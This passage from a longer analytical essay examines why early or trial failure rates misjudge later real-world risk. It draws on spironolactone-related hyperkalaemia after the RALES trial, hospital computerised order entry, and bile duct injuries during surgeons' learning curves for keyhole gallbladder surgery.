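Researchers who run a drug trial know how many people took the drug and follow them all, so they have the exposure figures that are missing for Waymo's encounters with school buses. The failure rate they find can still be a poor guide to wider use, because they choose patients who are likely to tolerate the drug and test them on a fixed schedule. Spironolactone, a heart drug, caused few serious problems in such a trial, but when doctors began prescribing it more widely, it apparently sent hundreds of people to hospital in one Canadian province.

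Spironolactone makes the kidneys excrete more salt and water, which relieves the swelling that heart failure causes. It also makes them retain more potassium, and too much potassium in the blood, called hyperkalaemia, can disturb the heartbeat and kill. A mild excess may not show up even on a heart trace, so doctors need blood tests to find it. The danger is greater when the kidneys work poorly, and when the patient also takes an ACE inhibitor, a standard treatment for heart failure that raises potassium. US regulators first approved spironolactone in 1960, according to the University of Dundee, so doctors had decades of experience with it before a large trial showed that it helped people with severe heart failure live longer.

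### The trial and its safeguards

That trial was the Randomized Aldactone Evaluation Study (RALES), which Pitt, Zannad and colleagues (1999) reported in *The effect of spironolactone on morbidity and mortality*. They randomly assigned 822 patients with severe heart failure to 25 mg of spironolactone a day and 841 to a placebo, on top of their usual drugs. They stopped the trial early, after an average of two years, because the benefit was clear. By then 46% of the placebo group had died, compared with 35% of those on spironolactone, which is about one fewer death for every nine people treated.

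*Hypotension and Renal Dysfunction*, a review article, reports that 14 patients on spironolactone and 10 on the placebo had severe hyperkalaemia. For every thousand patients, the drug prevented about 110 deaths and caused perhaps five cases of severe hyperkalaemia, though the difference in hyperkalaemia was small enough to be due to chance.

The FDA label for Aldactone, a brand of spironolactone, describes the precautions taken in RALES. The trial excluded anyone whose potassium was above 5.0 millimoles per litre. It also excluded people whose creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, was above 2.5 milligrams per decilitre or had recently risen by 25%. The investigators measured both every four weeks for the first twelve weeks, every three months for the rest of the first year, and then every six months. They could suspend the drug if potassium rose dangerously, and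 give it on alternate days to patients who couldn't tolerate the full dose. The average dose at the end of the trial was 26 mg a day.

### Wider prescribing in Ontario

*Rates of hyperkalemia after publication of the Randomized Aldactone Evaluation Study* (Juurlink, Mamdani and colleagues, 2004) examined what happened when ordinary doctors took up the treatment. The researchers linked prescription claims to hospital records for more than 1.3 million people aged 66 or over in Ontario from 1994 to 2001. Their main results concern people who took an ACE inhibitor and had recently been in hospital for heart failure. They used a time-series analysis, measuring rates over four-month periods and comparing those after the trial's publication with what the earlier pattern would have led them to expect.

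| Per 1,000 patients | 1994 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions for spironolactone | 34 | 149 |
| Hospital admissions for hyperkalaemia | 2.4 | 11.0 |
| Deaths associated with hyperkalaemia | 0.3 | 2.0 |

In 2001, Ontario had 560 more of these admissions (95% confidence interval 285 to 754) and 73 more deaths in hospital (27 to 120) than expected.

The comparison with 1994 somewhat exaggerates the effect of RALES. *Hyperkalemia associated with spironolactone therapy* (Dolovich, Gavura and Pottie, 2005) gives rates of 4.0 admissions and 0.7 deaths per thousand just before the trial was published. Both rates therefore roughly tripled after publication, whereas the table shows increases of nearly fivefold and sevenfold from 1994.

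Even so, the increase is large for the number of new users. If prescribing had stayed near its 1994 level until RALES, about 115 more patients in every thousand were taking spironolactone by late 2001, and about seven more were admitted to hospital with hyperkalaemia. If all seven were new users, 6% of new users had an admission they would otherwise have avoided, compared with an excess of severe hyperkalaemia of about 0.5% in RALES. The comparison is rough, because the trial figure is based on blood tests rather than hospital admissions, and some of the extra admissions may have had other causes.

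Juurlink and colleagues found no significant fall in deaths from all causes, but this is weak evidence that the drug had stopped working. If it cut deaths by 30% among the additional 11.5% of patients who took it, total deaths in the group would have fallen by only 3 or 4%, which would be easy to miss.

### Why Ontario's patients fared worse

In *Appropriateness of Spironolactone Prescribing in Heart Failure Patients*, Ko, Juurlink and colleagues (2006) studied 9,165 people hospitalized for heart failure in Ontario. Their average age was 75, compared with 65 in the RALES trial, and half were women, compared with 27% in the trial. Of the 1,502 patients discharged with a spironolactone prescription, 18% had shown a clear warning sign during their stay, a potassium level above the trial's entry limit of 5.0.

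Kidney function is harder to compare. Only 8% of the Ontario patients had creatinine above the trial's limit, but about 70% had at least moderate kidney disease according to their estimated filtration rate. Older people with little muscle produce less creatinine, so a normal level can hide poor kidney function. Many RALES patients probably had moderate disease too, since their median creatinine clearance, a similar measure, was 57 millilitres per minute. The 17% of Ontario patients with severe disease are more worrying. *Long-Term Effects of Spironolactone on Kidney Function and Hyperkalemia-Associated Hospitalization* (Yang, Kor and Hsieh, 2018) found that Taiwanese patients with chronic kidney disease who took spironolactone had about three times the risk of a hospital admission for hyperkalaemia as those who did not.

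A French appraisal, CNGE's *Appliquer les données de la science dans la pratique est parfois délicat*, points out that 40% of the patients in Juurlink and colleagues' study had diabetes, compared with 22% in RALES. Most had a form of heart failure in which the heart fills poorly, whereas RALES enrolled only people whose hearts pumped weakly. Many patients therefore took on the risk without good evidence that they would benefit.

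Interacting drugs probably contributed as well. In Ko and colleagues' study, 23% of the patients on spironolactone also went home with potassium supplements, and CNGE reports that 15% of those in the main Ontario study took anti-inflammatory painkillers. The FDA warns that combining spironolactone with either can cause severe hyperkalaemia. ACE inhibitors can't explain much of the difference, because 97% of RALES patients took one.

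Some doctors may also have prescribed too much. Pfizer, which makes Aldactone, recommends an initial dose of 100 mg a day for heart failure in general, four times the dose it recommends for severe heart failure on the basis of RALES. A doctor used to the general dose could easily have exceeded the dose used in the trial. Yang and colleagues found that the risk of admission rose with the dose.

Too little blood testing is a plausible explanation but hard to check, because prescription claims and admission records contain no potassium results. However, HCPLive (2006) describes research in which only two-thirds of patients on spironolactone had their potassium and creatinine tested. *Hypotension and Renal Dysfunction* cites an American study in which prescribing rose sevenfold after RALES, and 31% of patients had potassium or creatinine levels that would have excluded them from the trial.

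### A different result in Tayside

Doctors in Tayside, a Scottish region with about 400,000 patients, prescribed spironolactone far more often than doctors in Ontario. *Spironolactone use and renal toxicity* (Wei, Struthers and colleagues, 2010) also looked at people who took an ACE inhibitor and had recently been in hospital for heart failure. Their spironolactone use rose from 19.8 per 100 patients in early 1999 to 70.1 by late 2001, nearly five times Ontario's rate. Yet the whole region had only two hospital admissions for hyperkalaemia in the last quarter of 2001, compared with three in the first quarter of 1995. Among the heart failure patients, outpatient potassium levels above 6.0 fell from 9.9 to 6.9 per 100.

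Wei and colleagues credit careful monitoring. Their database included laboratory results, so their figures show how much testing patients received in each six-month period:

| | Patients on spironolactone | Potassium tests | Tests per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1999 | 1,018 | 5,246 | 5.2 |
| Late 2001 | 2,067 | 10,534 | 5.1 |
| Early 2007 | 2,564 | 17,649 | 6.9 |

In the two years after RALES, the number of patients doubled, and doctors kept testing each one about as often as before. The average of five tests per patient in six months is more than the trial required, but it includes tests that doctors ordered for other reasons, and a few very ill people may account for many of the tests.

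Doctors also acted on the results. Of the 578 Tayside patients whose potassium rose above 6.0 between 1995 and 2001, 78% stopped taking spironolactone and 6% reduced the dose. Penda's clinical officers in Nairobi, by contrast, often did not act on AI Consult's alerts when they first began receiving them.

Tayside's patients were not obviously safer to treat. Almost half of the heart failure patients took more than 25 mg a day. Of those who developed hyperkalaemia, 76% had previously had creatinine levels above roughly the RALES limit. High potassium was also much more common than in the trial, where fewer than 2% of patients on the drug had severe hyperkalaemia over two years. Some of the high readings were probably false. In a reply published by the BMJ (2010), a junior doctor described patients who had alarming results because their samples were left too long before analysis, and normal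 results when they were retested. But if most of the readings were right, supervision in Tayside worked mainly by catching high potassium before it did serious harm.

### How far supervision explains the contrast

In Tayside, doctors greatly increased their prescribing to ordinary patients without a surge in admissions for hyperkalaemia. We can't conclude that blood tests made the difference, because neither study measured testing in Ontario.

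Another reply in the BMJ lists several reasons for doubt. The Ontario patients were all over 65, while the Tayside patients included younger people. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they did not adjust for other risk factors. The rate of hyperkalaemia varied so much from one half-year to the next that the choice of start and end points could affect the result. In April 2004, Britain began paying general practitioners to carry out these blood tests, which may explain much of the extra testing by 2007, but not the results for 2001.

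Chance is a less convincing explanation, even though Tayside had so few admissions for hyperkalaemia. If about a sixth of its people were over 65, an increase on Ontario's scale would have meant nearly 30 extra admissions a year, or about seven a quarter. Tayside had two admissions in total in the last quarter of 2001. But Scottish hospitals may have been less likely to record hyperkalaemia as the reason for an admission.

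Tayside's doctors were also early adopters. Local researchers had taken an interest in spironolactone for high blood pressure, and about a fifth of the heart failure patients in Wei and colleagues' comparison were taking it before RALES was published. Doctors with this experience may have known whom to treat and what to watch for. Wei and colleagues expect other parts of the National Health Service to have similar monitoring, but their results could be too optimistic for a region that took up the drug later.

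Both studies compare the same place before and after RALES, so anything else that changed at the same time could have affected the results. Ontario's doctors might have begun testing potassium more often after 1999 and diagnosed cases they would previously have missed. *RALES study brings good news about spironolactone* (1999) recounts that the investigators announced their findings before publishing them, which also blurs the date of the change. The Ontario evidence is still much better than a comparison of two single years, because admissions rose abruptly within months of publication, after five years of slower change, and doctors already knew how the drug could cause the harm. Isolating the effect of supervision would require an experiment that randomly assigned clinics to either close monitoring or their usual practice.

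### Surveillance after approval

Drug regulators know that trials enrol selected patients, so they keep collecting evidence after approving a drug. Doctors and patients can report suspected side effects, for example through Britain's Yellow Card scheme. These reports can reveal a new danger quickly, but they can't give a failure rate, because many cases go unreported and the reports don't show how many people took the drug. Hyperkalaemia is also easy to overlook, since a doctor may blame heart failure when an 80-year-old with that condition dies suddenly.

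Linked health records help with both problems. They show how many people took a drug and include harm that nobody thought to report, so researchers in Ontario and Tayside could calculate rates. The FDA's Sentinel system does the same with American insurance claims and medical records, and since 2007 US law has allowed the agency to require manufacturers to do further safety studies. Such research can still be slow. Juurlink and colleagues did not publish their estimate of the extra deaths in 2001 until August 2004.

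Surveillance limited to the first years after approval would have missed the problem, because spironolactone was almost forty years old when RALES abruptly changed who took it. The drug itself stayed the same, so regulators need to watch for changes in who takes existing drugs as well as monitor new ones.

Prescribing instructions can also extend a trial's precautions to patients outside it. By 2014 the FDA was recommending potassium and creatinine tests one week after a patient with severe heart failure started spironolactone or increased the dose, then monthly for three months, quarterly for a year, and every six months after that. The NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service recommends a very similar schedule. Pfizer's more recent American instructions, in *Dosage and Administration*, also base the starting dose on potassium levels and kidney function. Even with these instructions, a busy doctor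 may not order the tests.

Excessive caution can also harm patients. Under the 2014 label, doctors were to stop or interrupt treatment when potassium exceeded 5.0. But Vardeny, Claggett and colleagues (2014) reanalysed the RALES data in *Incidence, predictors, and outcomes related to hypo- and hyperkalemia* and found that, with proper monitoring, the drug's survival benefit lasted at least until potassium passed 5.5. Wei and colleagues cite an American registry in which fewer than a third of eligible heart failure patients were taking spironolactone or a similar drug between 2005 and 2007. If the benefit in RALES applies to the untreated patients, withholding the drug from suitable patients could cause more deaths than hyperkalaemia does.

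## Computerised prescribing in hospitals: pioneers and later buyers

Software could have flagged some of the risky combinations when Ontario's doctors prescribed spironolactone with other drugs. With computerised order entry, doctors order drugs and tests on a screen instead of paper. The software can check each prescription against the patient's allergies and other drugs, flag a dose that looks wrong, and send the order straight to the pharmacy. How much it checks depends on the system and how the hospital sets it up.

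A hospital usually adopts computerised prescribing as a whole, so selection happens among organisations, as it does among electricity companies that try out energy-saving schemes. A pioneering hospital may have fairly typical doctors and patients, but it may also have programmers, money and committed managers that other hospitals lack.

### Hospitals that built their own systems

The best-known early evidence comes from Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, which had developed its own software. In *Effect of computerized physician order entry and a team intervention*, Bates, Leape and colleagues (1998) counted serious medication errors that nobody caught before they reached the patient. They compared six units over six months before order entry with the same units over nine months afterwards:

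| Uncaught serious errors per 1,000 patient-days | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors that injured the patient | 4.69 | 3.88 | −17% |
| Errors that could have injured the patient | 5.99 | 0.98 | −84% |
| Total | 10.7 | 4.86 | −55% |

The total fell by more than half, but about 86% of the fall came from errors that did no harm. The fall in injuries was small enough to be due to chance. The researchers also randomly assigned half the units to a team programme that changed the role of pharmacists, but the programme made no further difference. They did not randomise order entry, so other changes at the hospital could have contributed to the improvement.

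Basit Chaudhry and colleagues reviewed the wider evidence on health information technology, including electronic records and reminders as well as order entry. RAND (2006), the research organisation that ran the project, reported that a quarter of the 257 studies came from four institutions. The longer report behind the review, *Costs and Benefits of Health Information Technology* (Shekelle, Morton and Keeler, 2006), lists 19 studies from Brigham and its partner hospitals, 18 from the Regenstrief Institute in Indianapolis, 15 from the US Department of Veterans Affairs and 11 from Intermountain Healthcare in Salt Lake City. At the time, only 9.6% of American hospitals had order entry fully available, and half of those required doctors to use it.

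All four institutions had built their own systems over many years, whereas most hospitals buy theirs. Only nine studies evaluated commercial systems with a broad range of functions. Chaudhry and colleagues concluded that the technology can improve care, but that nobody knew whether other hospitals would get the same benefits or at what cost. Community hospitals lacked the resources to develop software and spend years making it work, as the pioneers had.

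Shekelle and colleagues add that the pioneers' software and working practices had evolved together, guided by enthusiasts on the staff. They argue that the treatment being tested included these enthusiasts as well as the software. The enthusiasts were often also the evaluators, which is a reason to suspect that even the pioneers' results were optimistic.

Chaudhry told Chin (2006), in *Dearth of data evaluating IT in doctor practices*, that the few studies of commercial systems at non-academic hospitals found some benefits, though fewer than at the pioneers. In the same article, an official at the agency that funded the review warned against concluding that large organisations benefit more. There was too little evidence to tell whether small hospitals benefited.

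Later research is mixed. Walsh, Landrigan and colleagues (2008), in *Effect of computer order entry on prevention of serious medication errors*, studied children at a general hospital that had bought its system. Serious errors fell by only 7%, compared with 55% at Brigham, and injuries did not fall. But a meta-analysis, *The effectiveness of computerized order entry at reducing preventable adverse drug events*, pooled 16 studies from acute care hospitals and found that order entry roughly halved medication errors. Injuries from such errors also roughly halved in the six studies that measured them. Most of the pooled studies were simple before-and-after comparisons, and the meta-analysis excluded research on children, which had produced the most alarming result.

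### Three children's hospitals

Children's hospitals in Pittsburgh, Seattle and Palo Alto, California, all bought order entry from the same vendor, Cerner, and all later published their death rates:

| | Pittsburgh | Seattle | Stanford (Palo Alto) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced order entry | 2002 | 2003 | 2007 |
| Patients studied | Transfers from other hospitals | All intensive care admissions | All inpatients except obstetric ones |
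| Months before and after | 13 and 5 | 13 and 13 | 82 and 18 |
| Death rate before | 2.80% | 4.22% | 1.01% |
| Death rate after | 6.57% | 3.46% | 0.72% |

*Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation of a Commercially Sold Computerized Physician Order Entry System* (Han, Carcillo and colleagues, 2005) examined 1,942 children whom other hospitals had sent to Pittsburgh for specialist care. *Does Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Kill Sick Kids?* (Morgan, 2007) reports that their average age was nine months and that 57% needed intensive care. Before the hospital introduced order entry, 39 of 1,394 children died. Afterwards, 36 of 548 died, compared with about 15 expected at the earlier rate.

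Measured differences between the two groups of children don't explain the rise. The odds of death were about 2.4 times as high after the installation, and 3.28 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.94 to 5.55) after adjusting for other risk factors. But the study had no comparison hospital. It compared the 13 months before the installation with only five months after, which didn't cover every season, so a bad season for infections could have contributed. The hospital also changed several other things at the same time.

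*Computerized Provider Order Entry Implementation* (Del Beccaro, Jeffries and colleagues, 2006) covers 2,533 admissions to a 20-bed children's intensive care unit in Seattle. After computerised prescribing began, deaths fell from 98% of the number expected for such sick children to 77%, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers also found no sign of a rise in the first five months.

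All of the Pittsburgh children had come from other hospitals, but only 284 of the Seattle children had. Among those 284, the death rate fell from 9.6% to 6.29%, which implies 12 deaths among 125 children before and 10 among 159 after. These counts give an odds ratio of about 0.6, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.3 to 1.5. Seattle may therefore have had a moderate rise that the study missed, but a rise as large as Pittsburgh's is very unlikely.

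The two groups of transferred children still differed a good deal. Those in Seattle were all in intensive care, and even before order entry they died more than three times as often as those in Pittsburgh. Ammenwerth, Talmon and colleagues (2006), in *Impact of CPOE on mortality rates*, asked seven experts to compare the studies, and concluded that the studies were "almost non-comparable" in design and implementation.

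At Stanford's Lucile Packard Children's Hospital, Christopher Longhurst and colleagues (2010) compared nearly 100,000 discharges from before and after the hospital introduced order entry. They used data from 42 similar hospitals to estimate the expected number of deaths. Stanford Medicine (2010) reports that mortality fell by 20%, or about 36 deaths over 18 months. The confidence interval was wide, from 0.8% to 40%.

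Longhurst stressed that this was a correlation. The hospital was also changing its intensive care staffing, starting a residency programme for nurses and introducing rapid response teams, which rush to patients who suddenly deteriorate. Becker's Hospital Review's *CPOE May Reduce Mortality Rates, Calif. Study Finds* notes that mortality had already dropped after those teams began work in 2005. The baseline years before order entry included time before that drop, so unless the analysis fully adjusted for it, some of the teams' benefit would be attributed to the software.

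The decision to publish may also have depended on the result. Longhurst said in Healthcare Innovation's *CPOE and Patient Safety* (2013) that his team had been tracking mortality for the hospital's board and decided to write a paper after seeing it fall. A hospital with unchanged mortality would have had less reason to publish.

### How an installation could delay treatment

Before order entry, Pittsburgh's doctors could write orders for a child still on the way, so that treatment could start on arrival. Afterwards, they had to wait until the child had arrived and been registered. *Perceived Increase in Mortality After Process and Policy Changes* (Schneider, Spooner and colleagues, 2006) lists this among several changes that accompanied the software. The hospital also moved dispensing from a satellite pharmacy to a central one, and doctors were further from nurses while entering orders.

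Each order also took more work. *Computerized order system linked with increased pediatric mortality* (Carr and First, 2014) reports that doctors spent longer entering prescriptions. According to MDedge, a medical news site, the software lacked working order sets, which are ready-made lists of the usual orders for a condition. After a doctor entered an order, a nurse had to activate it and the pharmacy had to process it before releasing the drug. The system sometimes seemed to freeze. The extra checks might prevent a wrong dose, and for most patients a short delay would do little harm. For a baby who needs a drug within minutes, the delay may be more dangerous than the errors the checks prevent.

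The Seattle hospital's leaders discussed Pittsburgh's problems with their counterparts there before installing the same system. Del Beccaro and colleagues used standard order sets to speed up ordering, kept a way to get emergency drugs without the software, and told doctors and nurses to keep talking face to face. They considered these lessons essential to their success.

Stanford also learned from earlier buyers and adapted Cerner's product extensively. It found that the time between ordering an urgent drug and giving it fell by 20%. Longhurst thinks this and doctors' easier access to nurses' notes may help explain the fall in deaths. Medication injuries did not change significantly, probably because the hospital already had few. If order entry saved lives at Stanford, it apparently did so mainly by speeding up care, the reverse of what seems to have happened in Pittsburgh.

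The effects of training and speed are harder to assess. Pittsburgh switched the whole hospital over in six days, three months after training its staff. Morgan found both facts surprising and argued that staff should train immediately before they start using a system. But Today's Hospitalist, a trade magazine, describes Stanford's introduction of order entry as "big-bang" too. Stanford had begun its project in January 2006, almost two years before the switch, so preparation time may matter more than the speed of the switch.

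Seattle's preparation was not flawless either. In *Systematic update of computerized physician order entry order sets to improve quality*, Leu, Morelli and colleagues (2013) describe how the hospital had created its order sets as opportunities arose, without a systematic process. This makes it hard to tell which of Seattle's precautions protected its patients, or how careful a hospital has to be.

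### Adopter selection or poor implementation

Poor implementation explains Pittsburgh's result better than adopter selection does. All three hospitals were children's hospitals that bought from the same vendor, but deaths rose only at Pittsburgh. According to Longhurst, the whole rise came in the first three months, and Pittsburgh's staff later found the causes and reversed it. If the hospital had been the wrong kind of organisation for the software, the problem would probably have lasted longer.

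Pittsburgh was the first of the three to introduce order entry, when few American hospitals had it, and Stanford, the last, reported the best result. This order also doesn't fit a simple account in which capable early adopters succeed and less capable latecomers fail. Later buyers could learn from Pittsburgh's experience. For these hospitals, an early failure rate would have overstated later ones.

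Setbacks and failures like Pittsburgh's were all too common when hospitals installed clinical software, according to Sittig, Ash and colleagues (2006) in *Lessons From "Unexpected Increased Mortality"*. Longhurst cites a study that tested whether the systems at more than 60 hospitals caught dangerous prescriptions. Performance varied dramatically, and the best hospitals used different vendors' products, so the choice of vendor doesn't seem to decide the outcome. In later simulations at more than 200 hospitals, described in Today's Hospitalist, the systems missed a third of potentially fatal orders. A hospital can therefore have order entry without getting much of the protection that Brigham's researchers measured.

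Selection could well explain part of the gap between the pioneers and ordinary hospitals. Brigham could change its own software when doctors complained, and some of its staff had spent years on the project. A community hospital with a commercial system may depend on the vendor and a small technical team. The same software would then produce more failures as it spread, even if each hospital did its best.

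The two explanations are hard to separate because early adopters are distinguished partly by their ability to implement software well. Adjusting for training, local adaptation and technical support would remove much of the effect of selection along with the effect of poor implementation. Without that adjustment, an analyst might blame the type of hospital for mistakes that any hospital could learn to avoid. Penda's clinics in Nairobi raise the same difficulty, since the organisation that chose to test AI Consult was also willing to coach its staff for months.

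The hospitals studied so far don't provide the comparisons needed to separate the effect of resources from the effect of rushed installation. Suppose that well-resourced hospitals all install carefully and poorly resourced ones all rush. If serious errors fall by 50% in the first group and 10% in the second, the 40-point gap could come from resources alone, rushing alone, or both. To separate the two effects, researchers would need well-resourced hospitals that rushed and poorly resourced ones that took care. Pittsburgh may be a well-resourced hospital that rushed, but it is only one hospital, and the published studies include hardly any poorly resourced hospitals that took care.

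If rushed installation causes most of the failures, a community hospital about to buy a system can copy Seattle's precautions and expect similar results. Those precautions may not be enough if the main cause is a shortage of specialist staff, because someone still has to maintain the order sets and fix problems as they arise.

Researchers could run an experiment with hospitals of different kinds that were about to install order entry, randomly giving half of each kind extra help with training and local adaptation. The effect of the help would show how much implementation matters, and any remaining gap between kinds of hospital that received the same help would suggest a lasting difference between adopters. Morgan reports that some people considered randomised trials of order entry unethical because its benefits seemed so clear, and argues that Pittsburgh's result was a reason to reconsider.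 This experiment would partly avoid the objection, since no hospital would have to go without the software.

Without such trials, the best guide to how often installations go badly is a count of published results. *Effect of electronic records on mortality among patients in hospital*, a systematic review, found a significant fall in mortality in 23 studies, no significant effect in 29 and a significant rise in only 2. This suggests that disasters on Pittsburgh's scale are rare, but the review covers electronic records in general, and many of the studies may have been too small to detect a rise. Hospitals may also be reluctant to publish evidence that deaths rose after they installed new software.

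## Keyhole gallbladder surgery: early failures that overstated later risk

Pittsburgh's trouble with computerised prescribing apparently lasted only a few months. Surgeons who took up keyhole gallbladder removal around 1990 each went through a similar early period, injuring far more patients in their first few dozen operations than afterwards. A forecast based on those early operations would have overstated the later risk.

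The gallbladder stores bile, and surgeons usually remove it because of gallstones. In the keyhole operation, called laparoscopic cholecystectomy, the surgeon works through small cuts with a camera and long, narrow instruments. Gibbs and Auerbach explain in *Learning Curves for New Procedures* that the surgeon sees a flat image on a screen and never touches the tissue by hand. The main serious complication is damage to the bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the gut. This typically happens when the surgeon mistakes the bile duct for the cystic duct, a side branch that has to be cut to free the gallbladder.

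French surgeons were performing keyhole gallbladder surgery in 1987, and a congress in October 1989 set off a wave of enthusiasm for it in the United States, according to *Surgical societies seek control of the "laparoscopic revolution"* (American College of Surgeons, 2021). *Diffusion of Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy Among General Surgeons in the United States* (1995) reports that 81% of American general surgeons had adopted it by early 1992. Most learned it in courses of one to three days and then operated without structured supervision, according to *The Revolution in Surgery That Saves Millions of Lives*, a historical review. Because nearly everyone started within about three years, the surgeons operating in the mid-1990s were largely the same people as in 1991, with more practice. Differences between early and later adopters therefore explain less of the change in failure rates here than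 for chatbots or driver assistance.

### The Southern Surgeons Club

*A prospective analysis of 1518 laparoscopic cholecystectomies* (1991) reports early results from the Southern Surgeons Club, a group of American surgeons at academic and private hospitals. Seven patients (0.5%) had an injury to one of the main bile ducts. The rate was 2.2% among the first 13 patients of each surgical group and 0.1% among later patients, which implies about six injuries in the first 270 patients and one in the next 1,250. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, but 13 is an unusual cutoff, and choosing it after seeing the data would exaggerate the contrast.

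Moore and Bennett (1995), in *The learning curve for laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, analysed 8,839 operations by 55 of the club's surgeons, 13 of whom caused 15 injuries. Their model put the risk of an injury at 1.7% in a surgeon's first operation and 0.17% in the fiftieth. They report that 90% of the injuries came within a surgeon's first 30 operations. Gibbs and Auerbach describe this figure as a prediction, which makes sense, since 90% of 15 injuries is 13.5, which isn't a whole number.

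The average rate over all 8,839 operations was 0.17%. Treating the 0.5% rate from 1991 as permanent would have overestimated this average about threefold, and using only each group's first 13 patients would have overestimated it thirteenfold.

The early figures were bad only for this kind of failure. In 1991, complications of any kind occurred in 5.1% of the club's operations, compared with published rates of 6–21% for open surgery, and patients went home after an average of 1.2 days.

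### How to estimate a learning curve

A learning curve shows how a user's failure rate changes with the number of times that user has done the task before. To estimate one, researchers number each surgeon's operations in order and record which ended in an injury. They then usually fit a logistic regression, which relates the odds of an injury to experience and other factors:

> log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × experience + effects of patient, surgeon and hospital

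Here p is the probability of an injury, and b is negative if risk falls with experience. Researchers have to decide how to measure experience. If they use the number of operations, the model assumes that each one cuts the odds by the same proportion. If they use its logarithm, each doubling does. Both versions can pass through Moore and Bennett's estimates for the first and fiftieth operations:

| Operation | Risk if each operation cuts the odds by 4.6% | Risk if each doubling cuts the odds by 34% |
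|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| 25th | 0.55% | 0.26% |
| 50th | 0.17% | 0.17% |
| 100th | 0.016% | 0.11% |
| 200th | 0.0001% | 0.075% |

The two versions give very different forecasts for experienced surgeons, and 15 injuries are too few to choose between them.

Survivorship bias can make the learning curve look too steep if surgeons who injure a patient early tend to give up the operation. Beginners may also choose easier patients, which would make the curve look too flat. Moore and Bennett found that experience was the only significant predictor of an injury, but there were so few injuries that they could easily have missed other predictors.

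In *Learning Curve for Robotic-Assisted Cholecystectomy*, Sheetz, Thumma and colleagues (2024) used similar methods to study a newer version of the operation, in which the surgeon controls robotic instruments. Their data were insurance claims from Medicare, which mainly covers older Americans, so they scaled up each surgeon's count to allow for other patients. They also assumed that a surgeon's first robotic claim after 2010 was their first robotic operation. Surgeons with earlier practice would make the learning curve look shorter than it is.

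### Early and later rates in the population

Before keyhole surgery, fewer than 0.2% of gallbladder removals injured the bile duct, according to *The Revolution in Surgery That Saves Millions of Lives*. In the early 1990s, hospitals reported rates of 0.5–1.5% for keyhole removals. The largest early survey, *Complications of laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (Deziel, Millikan and colleagues, 1993), found injuries in 0.6% of 77,604 American operations, with a lower rate at institutions that had done more than 100.

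Three sources give rates for an earlier and a later period. *Incidence and nature of bile duct injuries following laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (Richardson, Bell and Fullarton, 1996) audited 5,913 operations in the West of Scotland. *Outcome trends and safety measures after 30 years of laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (Pucher, Brunt and colleagues, 2018) pooled 151 studies from around the world. *Comparative Safety of Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Kalata, Thumma and colleagues, 2023) used Medicare claims.

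| | Injuries counted | Earlier rate | Later rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| West of Scotland | All bile duct injuries | 0.8% (worst year) | 0.4% (year to September 1995) |
| Pooled studies | As each study defined them | 0.69% (1994–99) | 0.22% (early 2010s) |
| Medicare | Those needing major repair | 0.3% (2010) | 0.1% (2019) |

All three rates fell, but each comparison has problems. If the Scottish operations were spread evenly over the five years, injuries fell from about ten a year to five, which could be chance. Pucher and colleagues found no significant trend over time after adjusting for differences between the studies, such as country and surgical technique. They also left out studies of surgeons' early cases, so their first figure probably misses some of the worst results. The Medicare rate halved some twenty years after most surgeons had learned the operation, so early practice can't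 explain that fall. American hospitals also changed their diagnosis codes in 2015, which may have affected the recorded rate.

Later rates of bile duct injury also differ from place to place. In New York State the rate has fallen to 0.08%, about the same as for open surgery in the past, and *Beyond the learning curve* (2016) attributes the fall to experience and better instruments. But *Major iatrogenic bile duct injury during elective cholecystectomy*, a Czech study, cites a large American cohort in which injuries needing surgery levelled off at 0.23%. *Bile duct injuries during open and laparoscopic cholecystectomy in the laparoscopic era* (2011) reports a rate of 0.90% for open and keyhole gallbladder removals combined in southwest Finland between 1997 and 2007.

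*Bile Duct Injury During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Bidarmaghz, Sabat and colleagues, 2024) reports bile duct injury rates of 0.08–0.3% in large studies. By that standard, the American rate of 0.6% in 1993 was two to seven times too high as a forecast, although some of the gap arises because later studies often count only severe injuries. The paper also cites evidence that injuries in keyhole surgery are more severe than those in the era of open surgery, so expected harm may still be above its old level even where the injury rate has fallen back.

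### Injuries by experienced surgeons

Practice did not eliminate the risk. For *Bile duct injury during laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (2001), Archer and colleagues sent an anonymous questionnaire to 3,657 American surgeons, and 45% replied. About a third of the injuries happened after the surgeon had done more than 200 of the operations, both among surgeons who had learned keyhole surgery during residency (the hospital training that follows medical school) and among those who had learned it later. Archer and colleagues conclude that at least a third of injuries may reflect basic errors of technique rather than inexperience.

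That share depends on how many of the operations experienced surgeons do, as well as on how often they injure a patient. If a surgeon's risk never changed, 80% of the injuries in a career of 1,000 operations would come after the first 200. A third is far below that, so surgeons could still have improved a good deal with experience. But it is strong evidence against the steeper curve above, under which injuries would almost disappear by the 200th operation.

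Other data also suggest a flatter curve than the Southern Surgeons Club's. In the West of Scotland, surgeons had done a median of 51 keyhole operations before an injury occurred, and one had done 247. A Belgian survey that Gibbs and Auerbach cite found an injury rate of 1.3% among surgeons with fewer than 50 operations and 0.35% among those with more, though even the lower rate is above the old rate for open surgery. In Washington State, 3.2 of every 1,000 operations early in surgeons' experience caused a major injury, compared with 1.7 later, according to *Common bile duct injury during laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (2001).

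Many of the remaining injuries seem to happen because surgeons misread what they see. Pucher and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 200 injuries in which Way and others traced over 97% of the errors to causes other than poor technical skill, mostly misperception. Even a skilled surgeon has no reason to stop if they wrongly believe they have found the cystic duct.

Nuzzo, Giuliante and colleagues (2005), in *Bile Duct Injury During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, surveyed 184 Italian surgical units about ten years after keyhole gallbladder surgery reached Italy. Surgeons described almost half of the operations that injured a bile duct as easy. They discovered 54% of the injuries only after the operation, when patients leaked bile, developed an infected or inflamed abdomen, or developed jaundice. A bile duct injury can therefore go unnoticed at first, but unlike a chatbot's wrong answer,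 it usually causes symptoms that bring the patient back.

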